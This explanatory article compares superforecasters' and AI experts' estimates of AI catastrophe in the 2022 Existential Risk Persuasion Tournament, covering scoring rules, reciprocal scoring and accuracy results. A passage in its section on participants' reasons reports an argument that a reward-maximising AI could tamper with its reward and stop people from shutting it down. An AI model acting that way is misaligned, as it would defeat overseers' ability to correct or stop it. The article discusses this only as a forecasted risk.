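# Forecasting skill, knowledge of AI and estimates of AI catastrophe

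## What does it mean to compare forecasters on AI catastrophe?

AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records have given very different probabilities that AI will kill a large part of humanity. No outcome yet shows which group is closer to the truth.

The best-known case comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters, who earn that name by high accuracy on many short-range questions, gave a median (the middle answer) of 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, against 12% for the tournament's AI experts, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. It is tempting to conclude that forecasting skill lowers the estimate, or that knowledge of AI raises it. A gap between two medians supports neither conclusion by itself,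 because three different questions are in play:

- Is one group's median estimate lower than another's?
- Among individuals, do people with better measured accuracy give lower estimates?
- When one person learns more about AI, does that person's estimate move?

These comparisons need different data. One round of answers is enough to compare medians. To relate accuracy to estimates, researchers need each participant's own record on questions with known outcomes. This became possible for the XPT only recently, with the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which scores participants on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. To measure the effect of learning, researchers need answers from the same person before and after.

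An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Six people estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe and receive an error score for their answers to a set of ordinary questions. They then spend a month reading about AI and answer again.

| Person | Background | First estimate | Error score (lower is better) | Estimate after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Superforecaster | 1% | 0.20 | 1% |
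| B | Superforecaster | 2% | 0.14 | 2% |
| C | Superforecaster | 3% | 0.20 | 3% |
| D | AI specialist | 8% | 0.20 | 8% |
| E | AI specialist | 10% | 0.14 | 10% |
| F | AI specialist | 12% | 0.20 | 12% |

The superforecasters' median estimate is 2% and the specialists' is 10%, a fivefold gap. Yet across the six people, the correlation between error score and estimate is zero, and nobody changed their estimate after the month of reading. The gap could be a selection effect, a difference that comes from who joined a group and not from what its members learned there. Perhaps D, E and F already worried about AI as students and entered the field for that reason, while A, B and C came to forecasting through an interest in elections. Conversely, if the reading had doubled all six estimates, learning would have had a large effect, but the gap would still be fivefold.

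This kind of selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who came to a Harvard event on the subject. Beforehand, their average estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI was 50.5%, while AI researchers averaged 16.2% on a similar question in 2023. The paper attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, and also to differences in wording and the two years between the surveys.

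### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast assigns a number to an event, which must be described exactly enough for anyone to tell later whether it happened. The number matters because words are vague. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, and that forecasters who seem to have been wrong can always say that the event nearly happened or is still on its way.

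Even so, one outcome cannot refute a forecast of 10%, since events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. Judging a forecaster therefore takes many questions. Forecasters are calibrated if their stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance occur. But calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. If one of ten possible events happens, someone who gave each a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but gave no indication of which event to prepare for. Someone who gave 60% to the event that happened and 5% to each of the other nine showed discrimination, the ability to assign higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

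The Brier score reflects both. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's record is their average score over many questions. In the ten-question case, the person who always says 10% averages 0.09, and the person with discrimination averages about 0.018. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

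Papers report Brier scores on different scales, so it is easy to compare them wrongly. Tetlock and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, use a scale from 0 to 2, on which a 10% forecast scores 1.62 if the event happens and 0.02 if it doesn't.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*. Her expected score is

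*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

Her report doesn't affect *p*(1 − *p*). The remaining term penalizes misreporting and is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Not every plausible scoring rule has this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, someone who believed the probability was 10% would do best by reporting zero.

For rare events, though, the Brier score barely penalizes misreporting. A person who believes 2% and reports 0.1% loses, on average, (0.019)², or less than 0.0004 of a point. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend a logarithmic rule for existential risks, which scores forecasters by the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If the event occurs, a forecast of 2% scores about −3.9 and a forecast of 0.1% about −6.9, whereas their Brier scores, 0.96 and 0.998, are nearly the same. A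 forecast of zero would score minus infinity, which no later scores could offset.

None of these rules can score a forecast until the outcome is known. Tetlock's remedy for vague prophecy was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) calls this "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the prediction is the death of all humans. (*P(doom)* is shorthand for the probability of doom.) If most people survived a catastrophe, they could still score the forecasts, but a single outcome would be little evidence of who forecasts better. If no AI catastrophe has happened by 2100, a forecast of 2% will score 0.0004 and a forecast of 12% will score 0.0144, and both would pass for good forecasts.

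Research on this subject therefore uses one of two substitute measures of *accuracy*. Short-run accuracy is a participant's score on XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Intersubjective accuracy is success in predicting what other participants will forecast. A person could do well on either measure and badly on the other. Researchers reward intersubjective accuracy through reciprocal scoring, in which separate teams of skilled forecasters try to predict each other's median forecast, so they can get feedback on a question about 2100 within days. The XPT used a form of this for its questions about years after 2030. Karger and colleagues call such measures a silver standard and real outcomes the gold standard, and warn that two teams may agree because they share a misconception.

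Some critics think the lack of close precedents is a more basic problem than slow feedback. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay since republished, contrasts AI extinction with car insurance. An insurer can consult a reference class, a set of similar past cases, such as accidents among drivers in the same city. The essay cites Tetlock's reply that even events that look unique, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, belong to some broader class, but argues that AI extinction is far less like anything in the past than those events were. The essay objects to using such probabilities to justify policy. Even if that objection is right, comparing groups of forecasters can still provide evidence, but only about what people believe and why.

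### Why medians

Published comparisons usually give medians because a few high estimates can greatly raise the mean when most estimates are small. If nine people say 0.1% and a tenth says 50%, the median is 0.1% but the mean is 5.09%, which is far from anyone's actual estimate. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people answered the question about extinction or severe disempowerment, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives their mean as 16.2% and their median as 5%. A mean three times the median suggests that a minority gave very high estimates. Reporting only the median hides that minority and the amount of disagreement within each group.

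### How forecasters become superforecasters

The label comes from a forecasting tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US intelligence research agency, began in 2011. Research programmes competed to produce the most accurate probabilities on questions that the intelligence community chose. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning programme, the Good Judgment Project. It gathered thousands of volunteers online and each year put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams.

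The tournament had more than 200 questions over its first years. Tetlock and colleagues mention questions about the price of Brent crude oil, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. The events were months to a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the project's top 2% of forecasters kept their accuracy two years in a row, across a wide range of topics. The top 2% of any large field will include some people who were merely lucky, and some of the experts whom the project consulted had expected these forecasters to fall back towards the average. Their continued accuracy is good evidence of skill, but it doesn't isolate the skill of individuals, because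 the chosen forecasters also gained able teammates and the title "superforecaster". Tetlock and colleagues say they still wanted to test how well the same people would have done without the title.

People qualify as superforecasters mostly through their accuracy on geopolitical and economic questions that close within about a year, while the XPT's longest questions close in 2100. Hadshar notes that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical fields such as AI, to long-range forecasts or to events unlike those in the past.

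### What an expert knows

Domain experts qualify for these studies by knowing a subject, and they don't need a forecasting record. But the subject varies, and "knowing about AI" can mean several things. The XPT teams' written arguments, which Hadshar summarises, draw on at least three bodies of knowledge.

Machine learning is the study of building systems that learn from data. People who know it well have a view on what current systems can do and how fast they improve. That knowledge is relevant to forecasting whether sufficiently advanced AI will exist by a given date. XPT forecasters, for example, argued over whether scaling laws, the regular gains from larger models and more data, would continue to hold.

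AI safety arguments concern what a very capable system would do and whether people could stop it. Forecasters disagreed about whether such systems would be misaligned, meaning they would pursue aims their developers did not intend. They also disagreed about whether these systems might act to prevent their own shutdown, and whether humans would give them control of critical infrastructure.

Another relevant kind of knowledge is about catastrophic risk in general, which is largely about what it takes to kill a great many people. Sceptics in the XPT pointed to the logistical difficulty of killing so many, and to the millions who live in very remote places. Others answered by pointing to biological weapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. A biosecurity specialist may be better able to judge these arguments than anyone who trains language models.

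An engineer may have worked on machine learning for ten years without reading any safety arguments, and a safety researcher may know little epidemiology. These different kinds of knowledge may not push an estimate in the same direction, so a finding about "experts" means little unless the study specifies what they are expert in. The groups of superforecasters and experts also overlap somewhat, because a superforecaster who spends a summer arguing about AI in a tournament learns more about it.

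### Which outcome, by when

The events in these forecasts also differ. In the XPT, an AI catastrophe means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or more than 800 million of the roughly eight billion people alive. AI extinction means that AI reduces the human population below 5,000. The institute has kept the 10% threshold for catastrophe in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public that began in 2025.

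"Existential catastrophe" is a looser term that usually covers both extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers, but the wording varies. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which is broader than the XPT's extinction question. The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". If AI systems took all power from humans without killing them, that would count under the survey's wording but would not be an AI catastrophe in the XPT's sense. Conversely, a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity could be a catastrophe in the XPT's sense without being existential, if the survivors were able to rebuild.

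An estimate can depend as much on how the outcome is defined as on who is forecasting. The XPT superforecasters' median probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%, more than five times their median of 0.38% for AI extinction by the same date.

Public comparisons often mix these events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) attributes a 25% estimate of human extinction within the next few decades to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. It sets this beside expert estimates of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 for an AI-related catastrophe. If the figures do refer to these different events, the disagreement is wider than the gap between them, because extinction is the narrower event.

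A forecast of AI catastrophe can also depend on how fast the forecaster expects AI to progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in the LEAP survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. So two people who answer 2% and 10% to a question that doesn't specify the pace of progress may agree about how dangerous a given level of AI would be, and disagree only about how soon it will arrive.

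## How far apart were superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament?

The superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 differed almost sixfold in the XPT. They differed by a larger factor for earlier dates and for extinction. Both groups had months to think and argue, and the organisers paid for good work, so the answers are more considered than those in an ordinary survey.

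### Who took part

The tournament had 169 participants. Williams, who wrote up its results on biological risks with the Forecasting Research Institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar reverses the two numbers, but this must be a mistake, because her own table of AI forecasts includes 88 superforecasters.

The institute worked with Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, to recruit the superforecasters. Some had earned the title in that project, and the rest had been top performers in the company's later tournaments on short-run questions.

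The Forecasting Research Institute recruited experts by advertising and by approaching academic departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements, according to a passage from the full report quoted in a reader's comment on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Eight of the 14 experts on biological risk were graduate students, so seniority was not required.

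Only about 30 of the 80 experts counted as experts on AI. The others specialised in other risks or studied existential risk in general, so figures for "XPT experts" mostly reflect the views of people who weren't AI specialists. The AI experts' medians come from a group about a third the size of the superforecaster group.

Many participants also dropped out, including 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts, according to a commenter on the institute's announcement. The AI medians cover 88 of the 89 superforecasters, so they apparently include forecasts from people who left early.

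### From private forecasts to team debate

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, and the organisers encouraged them to write down their reasons. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the later stages, superforecasters and experts debated each other and could revise their forecasts. Each team combined its members' reasons in a shared document, which set out the best case for the team's median, the case for higher and lower figures, and the main points of disagreement. The published medians come from the final stage.

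*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says that there were 59 questions and that participants typically spent dozens of hours on them. (The institute's later count of 172 presumably treats each date or version of a question separately.) One participant, commenting on the announcement, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single first forecast about pandemics. Feedback from others often took more than a week, by which time the participant had forgotten the details, and teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant had wanted calls instead of comment threads. These are only two recollections, but they suggest that the debate was slow and limited. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much.

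The organisers paid for both persuasion and accuracy. Participants could win prizes for good written reasons, and the institute tested bonuses for people who both wrote persuasively and predicted other participants' forecasts well. They measured accuracy for dates after 2030 by reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what others will forecast.

### How reciprocal scoring works

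Since nobody could wait until 2100 for a prize, the organisers scored participants on how well they predicted other people's forecasts.

Suppose Nadia thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 10%, and Tom thinks it is 1%. Both submit those figures as their personal forecasts, then predict the median forecast of each group.

| | Own forecast | Prediction for superforecasters | Prediction for experts |
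|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 10% | 3% | 9% |
| Tom | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Actual median | – | 2% | 12% |

Once all the forecasts are in, the organisers calculate the actual medians. Nadia's two predictions were off by one and three percentage points. If the organisers square the errors and add them, she scores 1 + 9 = 10. Tom predicted the superforecasters' median exactly but missed the experts' by eight points, so he scores 64. Nadia wins because the lower score is better. Her own forecast of 10% doesn't affect her score.

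In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues call this pairing of a forecast with a prediction of other people's forecasts "shadowing". *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed and tested the original, simpler method, in which forecasters predict the other team's median and the organisers use those predictions as the forecasts of the event itself. Unlike that method, the XPT's version lets dissenters state an unusual view without losing money. But its payments reward thought about AI only indirectly, to the extent that forecasters have to understand the subject to predict what others will conclude.

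The 2021 paper uses an example to explain why predicting other people's forecasts could lead forecasters towards the truth. Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who switches alone loses the prize. However, if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious modelling, their best strategy is to do it too.

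The argument assumes that people who think hard about a question will expect each other to reach the same answer. That is doubtful for AI catastrophe, because two groups who had thought hard about it ended up far apart. A participant who wanted a good score had to predict each group separately.

The original method also gives forecasters a reason to ignore private knowledge. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language should disregard it if the other team is unlikely to have seen it. The proposed remedy is to use large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the probability that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This remedy is reasonable for an article, but less convincing for judgement acquired over years of training models, which a teammate can't just come across.

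An experiment supports the method, at least over short periods. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned people to three groups. In the first, the most accurate forecasters would win $100. In the second, the same prize went to those who came closest to a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, winners were drawn by lot. On a standardised error scale where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for people paid for accuracy, −0.52 for people paid to match the superforecasters and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, people paid to match the superforecasters did slightly worse than those paid for accuracy but still better than the control group.

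So paying people to match skilled forecasters made them about as accurate as paying them to be right. But those questions resolved in less than four weeks, and the superforecasters they were paid to match were more accurate than everyone else. Nobody has shown that superforecasters are also more accurate in their forecasts for 2100.

### The estimates

Hadshar reports these median forecasts. The thresholds are again the death of more than 10% of humanity and a population below 5,000.

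| Outcome | Group | People | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the figures may not match their current views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

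For later dates, the gap between the two groups was smaller as a ratio but larger in percentage points. The experts' median for catastrophe was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about seven times for 2050 and just under six times for 2100. For extinction, the ratio fell from 200 to about eight. In percentage points, the gap in catastrophe estimates grew from about a third of a point to almost ten points. The percentage-point gap would probably matter more to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention. The ratios are more useful for seeing where the two groups' reasoning diverged, and they suggest that the groups disagreed partly about timing.

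The groups were closer on how likely a catastrophe would be to lead to extinction. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the experts' was 25%. These ratios are crude, because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other. Still, most of the disagreement about 2100 seems to be about whether AI will kill hundreds of millions of people at all.

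### Spread and overlap

Some AI experts were more sceptical than a typical superforecaster. Hadshar reports that the five AI experts who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, so at least three of them were below the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. Half of all the AI experts gave 3% or more. Some experts' estimates were therefore at least 12 times as high as others', while the median for all AI experts was about eight times the superforecasters' median.

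The superforecasters also disagreed among themselves. Among the 16 who were best at predicting others' forecasts, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. So at least eight superforecasters gave that figure or less, while half of the full group gave 0.38% or more.

The AI experts' median also depends noticeably on who is counted, because there were so few of them. Of the 29 who forecast extinction, 21 answered a survey after the tournament, and the median tournament forecast of those 21 was 2%, compared with 3% for all 29. For the 78 superforecasters who answered, it was 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for the full group. The gap between the groups remains, but 29 people are too few to support a statement as precise as "AI experts think the risk is 3%".

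### How much of the gap was about timing?

If the experts expected powerful AI sooner, they would give higher estimates for any fixed date. The shrinking ratios fit this explanation. The team documents also show plenty of disagreement about timing. One team wrote that most experts expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human work, within one to three decades. Forecasters with lower estimates replied that AGI would take a breakthrough, not just larger versions of existing models, and that enthusiasts had a history of predicting it too early. Those who expected faster progress pointed to GPT-3, PaLM and AlphaCode, language and programming models of the time, and said that recent advances had come faster than predicted.

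The survey after the tournament allows a rough test, because it asked participants to assume that advanced AI, defined in two ways, had arrived by 2070. "AGI" meant cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or that had transformed the world to a comparable degree. "Transformative AI" meant that world output in a single year had exceeded 115% of its previous annual peak.

| Median probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
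|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2100, if transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, if AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, if transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

Assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070 reduced the gap only from about ninefold to sixfold. The groups must therefore have disagreed about what AGI would do once it existed, as well as when it would arrive.

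Extending the period to 2200 had a larger effect, almost entirely on the superforecasters' estimates. Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters tripled their estimate when the period was a century longer, while the experts raised theirs only from 6% to 7%. The experts may have expected AGI to cause extinction fairly soon if it did so at all, and the superforecasters may have imagined a slower process.

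These comparisons need some caution because the first row covers extinction caused by AI, while the survey's conditional questions, as Hadshar quotes them, are about "human extinction" and don't mention a cause. Across the whole tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from all causes was 1%, the same as their answer assuming AGI. The difference in wording may therefore explain some of the apparent rise and some of the narrowing between the groups, especially by 2200, when other causes have had another century to act.

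### What reasons did they give?

The team documents sort arguments by whether they support a high or a low forecast and don't generally show who made them, so readers can't cleanly separate superforecasters' reasons from experts' reasons. Superforecasters tended to give lower numbers, so the arguments for low forecasts are probably the better guide to their thinking, but some AI experts would have agreed with those arguments.

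Much of that case was about how hard it is to kill everyone. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand are thought to live in uncontacted tribes, and that either group would be enough to keep humanity above the 5,000 threshold. Another team thought an AI at war with its human rivals would have as little reason to hunt down remote villagers as to exterminate raccoons. A third pointed out that the AI would first need chips, mines and robot factories, and that several of the strongest militaries would probably try to stop it getting them.

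The points about remote populations are good reasons to think extinction much less likely than catastrophe. They do little to justify a low estimate for catastrophe, since AI could kill more than 800 million people without reaching those populations. The sceptics had to support that estimate with other arguments, such as the rarity of disasters on that scale. Some expected governments to regulate AI successfully and keep it away from critical systems, and some thought AI would also help defenders, for example by speeding up work on vaccines.

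On the other side, one team's AI expert argued that a system that aims to maximise a reward signal may find it easier to tamper with the signal than to earn the reward by doing its task. If people noticed, they would want to reprogram it or shut it down. A capable system would foresee this, and the only way to protect its reward would be to stop people from interfering. The argument doesn't require the system to bear humans any ill will, only to pursue reward single-mindedly and be capable enough to win the resulting conflict.

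Other participants imagined people dying as a side effect of an AI's actions. An AI told to prevent corrosion might remove oxygen from the atmosphere, or an AI might cool the planet to keep its servers from overheating. Several routes to catastrophe didn't require AGI. One team worried about more limited AI in nuclear and military systems, or in the energy and food supply. Another worried about armed forces adopting AI they poorly understood. These routes matter more for the 10% threshold than for extinction. Anyone who took them seriously could give a substantial probability of catastrophe while doubting that AGI was near.

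The hardest disagreement to settle was about methods of killing that nobody has thought of yet, because little that happened during the tournament could have shown which side was right. Sceptics asked how an AI would kill so many people, and found the suggested answers, such as engineered pathogens or tiny self-replicating machines, implausible or impractical. More worried forecasters replied that a system cleverer than people could invent technologies that people haven't considered. If that is right, the lack of a convincing method today is weak evidence of safety. But the same reply can be made to almost any practical objection, which gives sceptics a reason to distrust it.

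The two groups disagreed less when the institute asked how to allocate resources. Both gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, and of the time of 100 additional researchers. But in the survey after the tournament, when participants divided $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin, even though they thought nuclear war was the more likely catastrophe.

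## Do individuals with better measured accuracy give lower estimates?

In the XPT, participants who did well on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025 gave long-run risk estimates similar to those of participants who did badly, but those questions are a weak test. Participants who did well on the tournament's other measure of accuracy, predicting fellow participants' forecasts, gave lower estimates.

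### How participants scored

The Forecasting Research Institute published its first accuracy results in September 2025. The 38 resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Participants' forecasts included quantities, such as the cost of hydrogen, and dates, such as the year AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The institute reports accuracy in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread, to compare performance across such different questions. The most and least accurate groups of XPT participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. If scores follow a bell curve, someone 0.18 standard deviations above the median does better than about 57% of participants. The difference was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it.

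Superforecasters therefore did no better than experts forecasting in their own fields. Perhaps the experts' knowledge made up for having less practice at forecasting, or perhaps 38 questions were too few to reveal a difference. They were enough to show that both groups were more accurate than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. Some of that gap may come from the time XPT participants put in.

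However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. This makes it harder to use the scores to judge anyone's views on catastrophe. The no-change rule did at least as well on these questions as a typical superforecaster, although it uses no information about whether AI systems would resist being shut down.

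Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing forecasters did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. This is a reason to trust a group's median over one member's answer, but it doesn't help in choosing between two medians that differ almost sixfold.

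### What a correlation near zero can rule out

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy with that person's estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. When the institute sorted participants into four equal groups by accuracy, the more accurate groups did not consistently give higher or lower median estimates of risk by 2100.

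How much this rules out depends on the number of people. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and with *n* people it is significant at the 5% level only if its size exceeds

*t* / √(*n* − 2 + *t*²),

where *t* is about 1.97 for a sample of this size. No correlation in the XPT can rest on more than its 169 participants, and leaving out the dropouts or looking only at AI experts would reduce the number further.

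| People compared | Number | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 169 | 0.15 |
| Those who stayed to the end (approximate) | 111 | 0.19 |
| AI experts only | 30 | 0.36 |

If better forecasters do give lower estimates, and the true correlation is −0.15, a study of 169 people would miss it about half the time. The true correlation would have to be about −0.21 for a study of that size to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

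The accuracy scores are also noisy, which makes real correlations look smaller. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, note growing evidence that forecasting skill is a stable trait, but a score on 38 questions reflects luck as well as skill. If half of the variation in scores came from luck, a true correlation of −0.21 between skill and risk estimates would be measured as about −0.15 (−0.21 × √0.5). So the XPT could easily have missed a modest relationship.

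A modest correlation could not explain the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. For a rough calculation, suppose estimates of AI catastrophe vary so widely that one standard deviation is a factor of ten, so that 2% is typical but 0.2% and 20% are both common. With a correlation of −0.15, a person whose accuracy is one standard deviation above average would give an estimate of about 1.4% instead of 2%. But the groups' average accuracy differed by 0.18 standard deviations at most, which would make one group's estimates only about 6% lower than the other's. Even a perfect correlation would make the ratio between the groups' estimates only 1.5, while the actual ratio is almost six.

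This calculation covers only the skill that the 38 questions measured. Superforecasters might have a larger advantage in some other skill that matters more for questions about 2100, but nobody has yet measured such an advantage.

The mix of questions could also have hidden a relationship between accuracy and risk estimates. When unlikely events fail to happen, people who habitually give low probabilities score well. Those people probably give low estimates for catastrophes too, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of biological and nuclear risk. On the AI questions, however, the people who scored well had expected fast progress, and they may be more worried about AI. These two effects would push the overall correlation in opposite directions and might cancel out, leaving it near zero. Calculating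 separate correlations for the AI questions and for all the others would be a better test.

### The AI questions

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. Three of the questions asked how well the best AI systems would score by June 2025 on standard tests of competition math (MATH), knowledge of dozens of academic subjects (MMLU) and reading comprehension on long texts (QuALITY). A fourth asked when AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group gave to these outcomes.

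| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

The experts did better on all four questions, although both groups gave each outcome a probability below 50%. The ratios measure how strongly each outcome favours the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters'. If the four questions were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65. Someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress would then be about 98% sure that the experts had it.

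But the questions are far from independent. The same few companies improved the same kind of system over the same period, and a model that gets better at competition problems usually gets better at other tests too. If the general speed of AI progress settled all four outcomes, so that the hardest, Olympiad gold, could happen only if the other three did, then the probability of all four would equal the probability of Olympiad gold. The experts put that at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%, a ratio of 3.7. The real strength of the evidence is between 3.7 to 1 and 65 to 1, and probably much closer to the lower figure.

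Forecasts about climate technology are another reason for caution. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI. Specialists may generally expect a lot from the technologies they study. If so, the experts did better on AI partly because AI happened to progress quickly.

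Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, examined an earlier tournament about AI progress on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and found no evidence of a general bias towards fast or slow progress. If forecasts lean neither way, outcomes should fall evenly across the range of values that forecasters thought possible, with as many in the lowest tenth as in the highest. The outcomes across all the questions together were consistent with that pattern.

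A forecaster who could predict AI test scores perfectly would still need to judge what highly capable AI would do. To estimate the risk of catastrophe by 2100, a person can multiply the probability that very powerful AI arrives by then by the probability that it causes a catastrophe if it does. Suppose a superforecaster had put these at 50% and 4%, giving 2%. If the test results persuaded her that powerful AI was certain to arrive, her estimate would rise to 4%, only a third of the AI experts' 12%. To reach 12%, she would also have to triple her estimate of the probability that such AI causes a catastrophe, and a high score on a mathematics test is little evidence for that.

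The superforecasters' mistakes are therefore a good reason to raise any of their estimates that relied on slow progress, but they don't show that the experts were right about the danger.

### Do people who predict others well know more?

However, the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts (a measure called intersubjective accuracy) gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This was true of both superforecasters and experts.

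If intersubjective accuracy is a good substitute for real accuracy, this is evidence that the true risk is low. It may be a good substitute, because predicting what two groups will conclude requires a participant to understand both sides' arguments and notice where her own view is unusual, and someone who does this well may also weigh evidence well. The 2021 experiment with reciprocal scoring gives only limited support for this, because it tested the effect of changing payments, not whether people who are already good at predicting others have better views about AI.

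People's tendency to assume that others think more or less as they do could also explain why the more accurate participants gave low estimates. Suppose the true median is 2%, and everyone predicts a figure halfway between that and their own estimate. A sceptic who believes 0.5% predicts 1.25% and misses by less than one percentage point. A worried participant who believes 30% predicts 16% and misses by 14 points. The sceptic appears much more accurate because her own estimate was closer to the median, although both made the same mistake to the same degree.

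This may well have happened in the XPT. Karger and colleagues report in their 2025 paper on the tournament that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk. This mistake would count against their own views on AI only if they had based those views on the supposed agreement of others, or if people who misjudge what others believe also tend to misjudge technology.

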